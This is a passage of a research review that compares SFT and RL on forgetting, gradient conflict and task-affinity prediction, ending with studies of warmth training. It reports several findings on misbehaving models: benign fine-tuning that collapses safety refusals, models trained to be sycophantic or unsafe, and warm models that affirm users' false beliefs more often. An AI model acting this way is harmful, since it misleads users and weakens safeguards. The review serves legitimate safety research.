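In a hypothetical example, two right answers and two wrong ones have advantages 1, 1, −1 and −1, and directions (10, 1, 0), (10, 2, 0), (10, −1, 0) and (10, −2, 0). The large first coordinate stands for what all the answers share, such as the language and layout of a typical reply. GRPO averages the directions weighted by advantage, which cancels the shared part and gives an update of (0, 1.5, 0). SFT has no negative weights, so the shared part remains, and a plain average of the same four directions gives (10, 0, 0). If a second task has the same shared part but its answers differ in the third coordinate, its GRPO update might be (0, 0,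 1.5). The inner product of the two tasks' updates is then 0 under GRPO and 100 under SFT.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into two upper bounds on the expected inner product I between the gradients of tasks i and j:

$$|I_{SFT}| \le M_i M_j \qquad\qquad |I_{RL}| \le V_i V_j$$

M bounds the typical length of the full direction S for the example answers, and V bounds the typical length of the remainder δ. Measured across 200 examples per task, the full direction for SFT had a length of about 7.1, and the remainder for RL had a length of about 0.01. These values give ceilings of roughly 50 for SFT and 0.0001 for RL.

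An upper bound of 50 doesn't show that SFT interferes. The true value could be zero, or positive, which would mean the tasks help each other. The RL bound is more informative, but it limits only the effect of a single step, not the combined effect of thousands. It also applies to raw gradients, which Adam rescales before updating the weights. A small inner product doesn't guarantee that the gradients are at right angles either, because two very short vectors can have a small inner product even when they point in opposite directions.

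Zhu and colleagues get from short vectors to perpendicular ones by assuming that the remainders for different tasks are nearly unrelated. This assumption held for their four subjects. When they trained separate models by RL and added up the weight changes, the combined model kept 94 to 95% of the specialists' performance, compared with 65 to 67% for SFT. The assumption did not hold for a fifth task, puzzle games such as Sudoku and mazes, which showed that RL can cause interference too. Combining the puzzle model with the mathematics model lowered performance by 6.0% on puzzles and 4.0% on mathematics.

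### Overlap is not conflict

The SFT gradients in *SFT Conflicts* mostly did not oppose one another, despite the paper's title. The cosines between weight changes from different subjects ranged in absolute value from around 0.1 to nearly 1, and only some pairs, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues derive a positive lower bound on the cosine for SFT, assuming that one large shared direction dominates every task's gradient.

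When two tasks' gradients agree, a small step along either one should help both tasks, yet accuracy on the other subjects fell. One possible reason is that this first-order estimate can fail when the weights change a lot, and the average weight change had a length of 7.4 under SFT, compared with 0.03 under RL. The choice of loss also matters, because the SFT loss measures how well the model predicts a teacher's written solutions. Two sets of solutions may share a style, so that learning either one makes both easier to predict while the model's own answers become less accurate.

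Overshooting along a shared direction can't be the whole explanation. If it were, averaging the SFT weight changes from the four subjects should have worked much better than adding them. But averaging kept about 67% of the specialists' performance, hardly more than adding did.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that RL forgets less because it stays closer to its starting point, an explanation that does not involve the angle between tasks. They measure that distance by KL divergence, which for a trained model π and its starting version π₀ is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π. As Zhu and colleagues restate the paper's theorem, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges, under certain conditions, to the fully correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

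Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a right answer in its usual style with probability 0.3, and a right answer in an unfamiliar style with probability 0.1. The closest model that is always right keeps the two right answers in the same 3:1 ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the original model is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If SFT uses only examples in the unfamiliar style, it pushes the probability of that answer towards 1 and the divergence towards log 10, or about 2.30. Both models are always right, but SFT has also changed the style of the answers.

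The two accounts are compatible, and Zhu and colleagues cite *RL's Razor* to explain why their RL updates were so small. But the accounts have different implications for SFT. If the damage depends on distance, SFT on examples close to the model's own answers should do little harm, whatever the angles between tasks.

A toy model shows how SFT could make a language model stop producing an old behaviour that it still represents perfectly. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) consider a model that gives old-style answers with probability β and new-style answers otherwise. In the simplest case, where the two kinds never overlap, the loss for SFT on new answers alone contains the term log(1/(1−β)), which is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero only when the old behaviour has gone. An RL-style objective pulls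 β towards a chosen target α, but that target includes the old behaviour by assumption, which accounts for part of RL's advantage. SFT also keeps the old behaviour if old answers make up a share λ of its data, with β = λ, which agrees with the success of mixed SFT. The toy model has no prompts, so it cannot represent a network that answers personal questions in a new way and mathematics in the old one.

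Evidence from a larger language model fits the distance account. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics only. For SFT they used worked solutions from a larger model, and for RL they rewarded correct answers to the same questions. The RL model stayed closer to the start in KL divergence. These are average scores over four benchmarks in each group:

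| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

SFT on mathematics improved other reasoning on average, although the score on coding problems fell from 29.7 to 21.9. The largest losses were on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. On HaluEval, where the model judges whether a statement contains a made-up claim, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing yes or no at random would score about 50, so the drop to 2.3 probably reflects a change in how the model formats its answers.

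### Learning rate and training time

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that changing the learning rate often fixes forgetting in SFT, which suggests that training on examples from outside the model is not the only cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools and tested nine older abilities, including mathematics, code and refusing harmful requests. Compared with another SFT setting, one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but retained 9.27 points more on the older abilities.

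Developers tend to choose the settings that do best on the new task, which would have hidden this. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, where earlier work had reported severe forgetting under SFT, SFT with gentler settings matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that has seen the example answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. After they tuned both methods for old and new abilities together, SFT did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use. But on bar-exam questions, with at most 3 points of forgetting allowed, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. So on-policy data still seems to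 help, though less than it appeared to in comparisons with poorly tuned SFT.

It is still unclear why the learning rate matters so much. Several measures of how far the weights moved showed no noticeable difference between runs that forgot badly and runs that did not. This counts against a simple version of the argument that large SFT updates cause forgetting. Most of the losses appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or replies to harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores held up better, so the model may have kept much of its knowledge while getting worse at producing a usable answer.

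Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also challenge the evidence. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model as Huan and colleagues on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and weak or negative transfer. They then kept training for eight passes. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first, recovered, and ended above the starting point. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding problems and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following, two kinds of task on which Huan and colleagues had reported losses.

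The quality of the solutions also mattered. Ren and colleagues kept the same questions, about 20,000 of them, but swapped in solutions written by people, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. Coding accuracy then fell to 20.4%, with little or no recovery. When they used only the concise final part of the checked solutions, accuracy rose slightly, to 40.3%. The loss function, questions and starting model were the same each time, so they can't explain the difference.

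Model size limited the benefits. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark and kept producing long answers, apparently because it had learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning but not to reason. Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions and with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on its reward.

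Joshi and colleagues recommend gentler training, whereas Ren and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate further weakened already weak transfer in short runs. Much of this difference comes from their starting points. Ren and colleagues trained raw pretrained models that had not yet learned long reasoning, so more training added ability. Joshi and colleagues mostly asked how to preserve abilities a model already had, which is the problem a developer faces when making a finished assistant warmer.

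### Damage with little conflict

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety, comes closest to separating the effect of conflict from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The researchers fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning on just a hundred examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 75.4% of harmful requests unsafely, up from 6.2%.

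To test the role of conflict, they ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled the gradient from training on harmful answers. A close resemblance means that training on the example works against safety. They then trained three models, the original and two versions with extra safety training, on the 100 examples with the least resemblance and, for comparison, on 100 random ones. Using the selected examples instead of random ones reduced unsafe answers from 76.2% to 52.7%, from 83.0% to 54.2% and from 63.4% to 54.6%. A second ranking method gave smaller reductions in two cases and an increase in the third, from 63.4% to 70.6%.

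Choosing low-conflict examples usually reduced the damage but never came close to preventing it. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict is not necessary for the collapse. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because even the lowest-conflict examples in a dataset may still conflict a little. It does show that developers can't make fine-tuning safe just by filtering out the examples that conflict most.

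The safe behaviour was also easy to restore, which suggests that the ability to refuse was unused rather than lost. After training on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples restored refusals completely. In one model, starting the reply with an apology cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training.

Fine-tuning harmed knowledge less than safety, but the harm was not trivial. The original Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, it scored 68.2% after 100 examples and 65.3% after 5,000. These scores do not show how much multi-step reasoning the model lost.

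### What carries over to a social disposition

These experiments trained models on mathematics, science, code, logic, tool use, law or general instruction following. None trained a model to be warm, empathetic or agreeable, and the losses varied so much with the data and settings that no single figure can be applied to warmth training.

SFT on warm replies alone resembles a stage in staged training, since the data contains no examples of solving equations. Some loss of reasoning is plausible even if the gradients for warmth and mathematics never conflict. Longer training on warm replies is unlikely to bring the recovery that Ren and colleagues saw, because their model was being trained on long solutions.

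The Alpaca results also show why a same-data control matters. Training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, which have no particular social style, removed most of a model's measurable ability on MMLU.

RL gives more reason for optimism, but the theory covers rewards for warmth less well than rewards for mathematics. The cancellation in GRPO works for any reward, including a warmth score, but it removes only what all the answers to a prompt have in common. If the warmer answers in a group also tend to leave a user's mistake uncorrected, the update will reinforce both tendencies. The theorem behind *RL's Razor* assumes a binary reward, so a model has nothing left to gain once it is always right. A warmth score is usually a matter of degree, so training can keep moving the model away from its starting point for slightly higher scores. Experiments that apply RL directly to empathy are therefore a better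 guide than those that reward correct mathematical answers.

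## Can interference be predicted before training?

Before a full training run to make a model warmer, a developer would like to know how much the training will harm the model's reasoning. That requires an estimate of *task affinity*, a measure of how much training on one task helps or hurts another. The three main ways to estimate it are to compare the tasks' gradients, to use gradients to estimate the result of fine-tuning, and to run a short version of the training. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on images, molecules and knowledge questions.

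### The lookahead score

The best-known measure of task affinity comes from Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. They take one training step on task i, check what it does to the loss on task j, and then restore the old parameters. The score is

$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after a step on } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}$$

Suppose the reasoning loss is 0.800 before a training step on warm replies and 0.812 after it. The ratio is 1.015, so Z = −0.015, meaning the step raised the reasoning loss by 1.5%. A positive Z would mean the step lowered the loss.

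The Taylor expansion used earlier for gradient conflict shows what the score depends on:

$$Z_{i \to j} \approx \frac{1}{L_j}\left(\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H_j\, g_i\right)$$

The inner product is the same in both directions, but the loss and the curvature differ. If we ignore curvature, a reasoning step at the same learning rate would also raise the social loss by 0.012. If the social loss is 2.4, the score in that direction would be only −0.005.

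The learning rate η can determine whether a step on one task raises or lowers the other task's loss. If the inner product is 1 and the curvature factor gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ is 20, a step with η = 0.05 lowers the other task's loss by 0.025, but a step with η = 0.2 raises it by 0.2. Fifty and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained all 511 combinations of nine face-recognition tasks. At the usual learning rate, the groupings that had worked best at twice that rate were 1.2 to 3.2% less accurate than the best groupings.

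Scores also change during training. In the first steps, every task seemed to help every other task by a similar amount, but differences soon appeared. Groupings based on scores from the whole run beat random ones by 5.13%, compared with only 3.67% for groupings based on the first quarter. Early scores may be more informative for a language model, because it has already learned a great deal before warmth training starts, whereas these networks had to learn the tasks together.

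Fifty and colleagues used the average score to pick a training partner for each of the nine tasks. Most choices were good, but for one task they picked the worst partner available. All the candidates had nearly the same score for that task, so small differences between scores should be treated as weak evidence.

### Comparing gradients

The estimate that takes the least compute is the cosine between two tasks' gradients at the starting checkpoint, which requires no training steps. The similarity of the texts themselves is not a good substitute. *GradientSpace* (2025) reports that similarity of meaning poorly predicted similarity of gradients across 500 pairs of texts. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), neither similar style nor similar meaning explained why training on text classification improved GSM8K scores.

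In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that gradients can predict forgetting in language models. They split four multiple-choice benchmarks into questions a model already answered correctly and questions it got wrong, then trained it on the wrong ones. Among the known questions whose gradients opposed the training gradient, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third, as measured by inner product. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the strongly opposed questions and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. Models forgot more of the strongly opposed questions in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the difference was small for one Llama model on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%).

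Conflict may not explain the whole gap. An inner product grows with the length of the gradients, and a question that a model barely gets right tends to have a long gradient. A small change to the model is also enough to make that answer wrong. Ranking the questions by cosine instead would remove the effect of gradient length.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients in models that had already become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of code examples with the gradients of the models' own harmful answers to unrelated questions. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. A developer could not make this comparison before training, because it requires both the harmful model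 and its answers.

### Estimating the fine-tuned model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, use gradients to estimate the result of an entire fine-tuning run. LoRA changes a model's weights very little, by less than 0.2% of their overall size in these experiments. Over such a short distance, the model's output is close to a straight-line function of the add-on's weights. The method has four steps:

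1. Compute the gradient of the output for every training example once, in the original model.
2. Compress each gradient to a few hundred numbers.
3. For any set of tasks, solve a small regression to estimate the weights that fine-tuning would reach.
4. Use those weights to estimate accuracy on each task.

The affinity between two tasks is then the average estimated performance on one of them over many random sets that contain both.

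Li and colleagues checked the estimates on 50 random combinations of three language tasks, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average error was below 5%, or 7 to 8% with the strongest compression, and the method took 105 times less computation than full fine-tuning. For a model with 80% accuracy, an error of 5% amounts to 4 points, which is as large as many of the side effects a developer would want to detect. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.6 with the true results, so they explained at most 36% of the variation between combinations.

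These were also classification tasks with a few possible answers. In a long mathematical solution, an early mistake can make every later step wrong, so a linear approximation may work less well. The approximation also leaves out how gradients change as the weights move, and those changes can make harmless training harmful.

The compute saved by estimating task affinity from gradients is most useful when there are many tasks to compare. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) reports 1 to 5 GPU-hours for a gradient-based estimate, compared with 93 to 306 for the method of Fifty and colleagues. A developer with a single set of warm replies probably has enough compute to train on some of them and measure the result.

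### Running a pilot

A short pilot run measures the effect of joint training directly, but it may not predict the final result. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained 36 networks on different combinations of visual tasks. The loss after one pass through 20% of the data correlated at 0.49 with the final loss. That was enough to choose decent groupings with about a twentieth of the computation, though usually not the best ones.

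Short pilot runs can miss damage that develops slowly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of them deteriorated only after much longer training. A short pilot might therefore detect that a model has stopped using an ability but miss the later loss of the ability itself. It can also overestimate the damage, since Ren and colleagues found that many scores fell early in training and later recovered.

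Results from a different model are a poor substitute for a pilot run. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), training on the same general chat data lowered a small Qwen model's GSM8K score by up to 16 points but raised a Falcon model's score.

Several researchers have looked for early signals that could replace tests of the tuned model:

- **Agreement between successive gradients.** *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the average cosine between one training step's gradient and the next to help predict how well fine-tuning will go. A low value suggests noisy or contradictory examples. This describes how well a dataset teaches its own task, which is a different matter from its effect on reasoning.
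- **Distance from the starting model.** Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence tracked forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each comparison included only six models.
- **Overlap between trained add-ons.** Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, train a LoRA add-on for each task and measure how far the directions of their weight changes overlap. Tasks with more overlap gained more from training together. But the measure has no sign, because reversing a weight change leaves its score the same. It can't distinguish a task that helps from one that pushes the opposite way.

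### Joint training and training in stages

An affinity measured under one kind of training may not apply to another. Standley and colleagues compared two kinds of affinity between visual tasks. Joint-training affinity is the average change in performance when a network learns two tasks together. Transfer affinity, a measure from earlier work, is the benefit of learning one task first and then adapting the network to the other.

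Depth estimation and surface-angle estimation had the highest transfer affinity of any pair of tasks, but in a small network they did slightly worse when trained together. The best pair for joint training was surface-angle estimation and edge detection, whose transfer affinity was among the lowest. Across four settings, the correlation between transfer affinity and joint-training affinity ranged from −0.12 to −0.24, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

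However, each setting had only ten pairs of tasks, so a measured correlation of −0.12 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.55. The study therefore gives no support for using one kind of affinity in place of the other, but it can't rule out a moderate link. For warmth training, developers would be safest measuring affinity in the same kind of run they plan to use.

Wu (2026), in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, ran into this problem with a language model when trying to divide seven subjects, five in mathematics and two in programming, among four LoRA add-ons. To find out which subjects helped each other, Wu used *transfer probes*, training a fresh add-on on one subject at a time and testing it on 80 problems from every subject before and after training.

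Some of the results looked promising. Across all the probes that trained on another area of mathematics, 111 statistics answers went from wrong to right and 36 went the other way. But no effect of one subject on another passed a correction for multiple tests in both of two runs. Wu then built the grouping that the probes predicted would do best, and compared it with two alternatives:

| Grouping | Accuracy | Difference from grouping by subject |
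|---|---|---|
| Related subjects together | 50.4% | – |
| Every subject spread evenly | 47.8% | −2.5 points |
| Based on transfer probes | 47.9% | −2.4 points |

The grouping based on the probes beat the even spread by 0.11 points (95% interval −1.25 to 1.54), so the probes added essentially nothing. Wu recalculated the forecast for how the add-ons were actually used, and by that forecast the probe-based grouping should have beaten the grouping by subject by 2 points.

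It is hard to say why the forecast failed, because so much changed between the probes and the final test. The probes started from a fresh add-on and used one subject at a time, while the final training started from a partly trained add-on, mixed the subjects and used less data from each. The test problems were different too, and Wu trained each grouping only once. The result is a good reason not to apply a probe's findings to a different setting, but it is weaker evidence against probes that match the planned training. A developer who adds warmth in a single stage can use the same starting model, data and learning rate for the probe and the final training.

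### Must the tasks share examples?

Zhang and Cheng (2026) raise a more basic objection to comparing gradients. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, they argue that gradient similarity reveals a relationship between tasks only if the tasks share training examples. They define overlap as the number of shared examples divided by the number of distinct examples in the two sets combined. Two sets of 100 examples with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%.

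The evidence comes from chemistry, where one molecule can have labels for many properties. The study tested whether the cosine between two properties' gradients matched the correlation between the measured properties. In a dataset of 1,427 compounds labelled for 27 kinds of side effect, the two matched very closely (r = 0.94). The study then split up the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer of them. The match stayed above r = 0.65 when the overlap was more than 40%, but fell below 0.25 and was no longer significant when the overlap was under 30%.

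In a separate test, Zhang and Cheng found a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training. This figure is more relevant to predicting interference, but they measured the benefit on classification tasks, and their classification datasets had overlaps of about 80% or more, so it is unclear whether the link holds when tasks share few examples. A dataset on 21 proteins appears to be an exception to the threshold, since its average overlap was only about 20% and it still gave r = 0.67. Zhang and Cheng attribute this to particular pairs whose overlap was as high as 60%.

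There are good reasons to doubt that Zhang and Cheng's rule applies literally to language models. If it did, comparing gradients from warm conversations and mathematics problems would be pointless, because the two have no prompts in common. Zhang and Cheng argue that gradients from separate examples are independent and so contain no information about how the tasks are related. But independent samples can still give good estimates of each task's average gradient, and the angle between those averages depends on the tasks. Splitting up 1,427 compounds also left fewer for each task, so noisier gradients may partly explain the weaker match.

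Experiments with language models also count against a strict threshold. Yang and colleagues compared known and unknown questions that were separate by design, and the questions' gradients still predicted forgetting. In *ChemOPD*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used gradient cosines to group 20 chemistry tasks, each with its own data. Ten fresh samples of the data all led to the same grouping, so the cosines were not just noise. On 20 of 31 measures, models trained on the groups beat a model trained on all the tasks, though specialising may have helped regardless of how the tasks were grouped.

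Warm conversations differ from mathematics problems in topic, length and format as well as in tone. If the two gradients conflict, a developer can reasonably expect training on those conversations to do some harm to mathematics performance. To attribute that harm to warmth, the developer needs a same-data control, which uses the same prompts as the warm data.

### How far does a trained manner spread?

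Behavioural side effects may be easier to forecast than changes in reasoning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, such as medicine. They then measured how often the models behaved the same way on other topics. The two rates were closely related:

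$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{other}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{trained})$$

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a rate of 50% on the trained topic predicts 31% on the other topic, and a rate of 84% predicts 50%.

For each pair of topics, one line fitted all five models well, with R² of at least 0.9 in the main comparisons. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA adapter mostly moved a model along the same line, so when the behaviour spread less, the model had generally learned less of it in the first place.

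Sycophancy was almost as common on new topics as on the trained one. This suggests that a social disposition may be hard to confine to emotional conversations, although Mukherjee and colleagues did not train warmth itself. Their forecast also requires the behaviour rate on the trained topic, which a developer knows only after some training. They did not test whether the models became worse at reasoning.

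### A test for warmth

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no direct comparison of gradients from empathy or persona data with gradients from reasoning data. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) was the closest match by name, but its "warmth gradient" is a series of increasingly warm instructions, not a gradient computed from a training loss. The comparison is feasible with existing methods and could go as follows.

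**Write matched replies.** Take a few thousand ordinary prompts and write two replies to each, one neutral and one warm, with the same facts and advice and about the same length. Compute the average gradient for each set in the model that is due to be trained. The inner product with the reasoning gradient then splits into two parts:

$$g_r \cdot g_{warm} = g_r \cdot g_{neutral} + g_r \cdot (g_{warm} - g_{neutral})$$

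The first part is the effect of training on these conversations at all, and the second is the effect of warmth. If the inner product is −0.36 for the warm replies and −0.30 for the neutral ones, warmth accounts for only −0.06, a sixth of the predicted harm. Cosines don't add this way, so they can't replace the inner products here.

A test for interference should cover several kinds of reasoning, such as school arithmetic, competition mathematics, code, logic puzzles, and arithmetic problems in which the user also mentions feeling upset. The reasoning gradient should reflect correct answers and not just a teacher's style. One way to do this is to use the gradient from RL on competition mathematics, where the reward depends on the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) compares the gradients of several training methods with this one.

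That work also repeats each measurement with four random seeds and reports the error. Doing the same here would show whether the warmth part of the inner product can be distinguished from zero. If not, that part gives no basis for predicting harm or benefit. Taking a few real steps with the planned optimiser and recording the lookahead score would show whether Adam's rescaling changes the result.

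Researchers should write down a prediction that ranks the kinds of reasoning by expected loss and specifies which losses should be larger with warm replies than with neutral ones. With five kinds, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of being completely right.

The pilot should train one copy of the model on the neutral replies and another on the warm ones, with the same prompts, order and settings, and repeat both runs with new seeds. It should test the copies early, midway and at the end, because behaviour and underlying ability may change at different speeds. Both copies should answer the same problems, and the tests have to be large. Wu estimates that detecting a 2-point change in a single subject would take about 1,700 to 3,400 problems with two answers to each, several times the size of MATH-500.

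## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Two research teams have trained models on warm and less warm versions of the same conversations, which is close to a same-data control, but they disagree about the result. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth makes models less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reply in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the decline comes from fine-tuning on chat conversations, whatever their tone.

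### Five warmer models

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing and code. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking, with instructions to add empathy, reassurance and validation of feelings while keeping all the facts.

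The team fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these replies. To measure a text's warmth, they compared the probability that GPT-2, a small older model, assigned to it after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the tuned models' replies warmer. The GPT-2 score rose quickly during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team tested each model after two passes.

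The design assumes that the rewriting changed only the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten messages. Cheung and Yang also used GPT-4o for rewriting in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They checked 100 samples by hand and judged that 95% had kept their content.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports an audit of 15,705 pieces of advice that a model had rewritten with instructions to change the register but keep the verdict and stance. Only 36.5% kept their original persona, and 38% of the "stoic" replies became "healer" replies. Rewriting can therefore change the stance even when it preserves the facts, and the warm models may have learned from the change in stance as well as the change in register.

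### More errors, especially with sad users

The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the 125 questions in Disinfo, which are about conspiracy theories and other false claims. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the team reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample, it agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time.

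Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for model and question set. In a plain-language summary, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of coughing during a heart attack. Most models answer that coughing does not help, but a warm model might answer that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

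The team then added personal remarks to the same questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Without a stated belief, the gap was already 7.6 points in the same regression, as reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with more detailed tables. Stating a false belief therefore added about 3.4 points to the gap.

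The earlier version also gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points warm training added to the error rate, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
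| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

These are simple averages, so they differ slightly from the regression estimates. The 11-point figure for false beliefs also includes questions with other personal remarks, so it is higher than the 8.6 points here.

Every model made more errors in every column. When the user was sad, the gap was much wider than on plain questions for Qwen-32b and the two Llama models, but smaller for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

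### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The paper's abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher in warm models than in the originals, a range that describes the worse cases rather than the average. In the detailed tables, the rise reaches 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition. Nearly all of those involve Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. Only Qwen-32b goes above 20 points, when the user is sad or angry or says the stakes are high. The tables average over four question sets, so the rise on a single set can be larger.

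The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changes the unit from percentage points to per cent, stating that warm chatbots made 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. If a model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, a rise of 10 percentage points means 20 wrong answers, but a rise of 10 per cent means only 11. The average relative rise in the study was 60.3 per cent, so the press release's wording understates the typical effect, while the abstract's range overstates it.

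### Did the models become less capable?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks to find out whether warmth was really responsible. They began with MMLU and GSM8K, to see if the models had become less capable in general. GSM8K is the only reasoning test in the study. The scores, in per cent, are again from the earlier version:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
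|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 63.8 | 55.2 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5 | 70.5 | 84.9 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 81.7 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama-70b | 83.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

Arithmetic accuracy hardly changed. GSM8K scores fell by 0.8 points on average, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a small loss is possible but a large one is unlikely.

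The team treats Llama-8b's fall of 8.6 points on MMLU as the one exception. But GPT-4o's score also fell, by 2.1 points, and its confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap. Changes in how the models format their answers might explain part of these losses. Cheung and Yang avoided multiple-choice tests in their safety experiments because warm training makes models worse at keeping to the required format. MMLU scores also fell modestly in all four of their models after training on warm, de-escalating replies.

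The warm models' answers were shorter than the original models', averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After adjusting for length, the average rise in errors was still 6.99 points.

Refusals are another possible confounder, because the team left them out of the scoring except on Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama-70b refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm one refused only 50. If the original refused the hardest questions, leaving them out made it look more accurate. But refusals can't explain the main result, because Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b refused slightly more medical prompts after warm training and had the largest drops in accuracy on plain questions.

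### Cold replies and warm instructions

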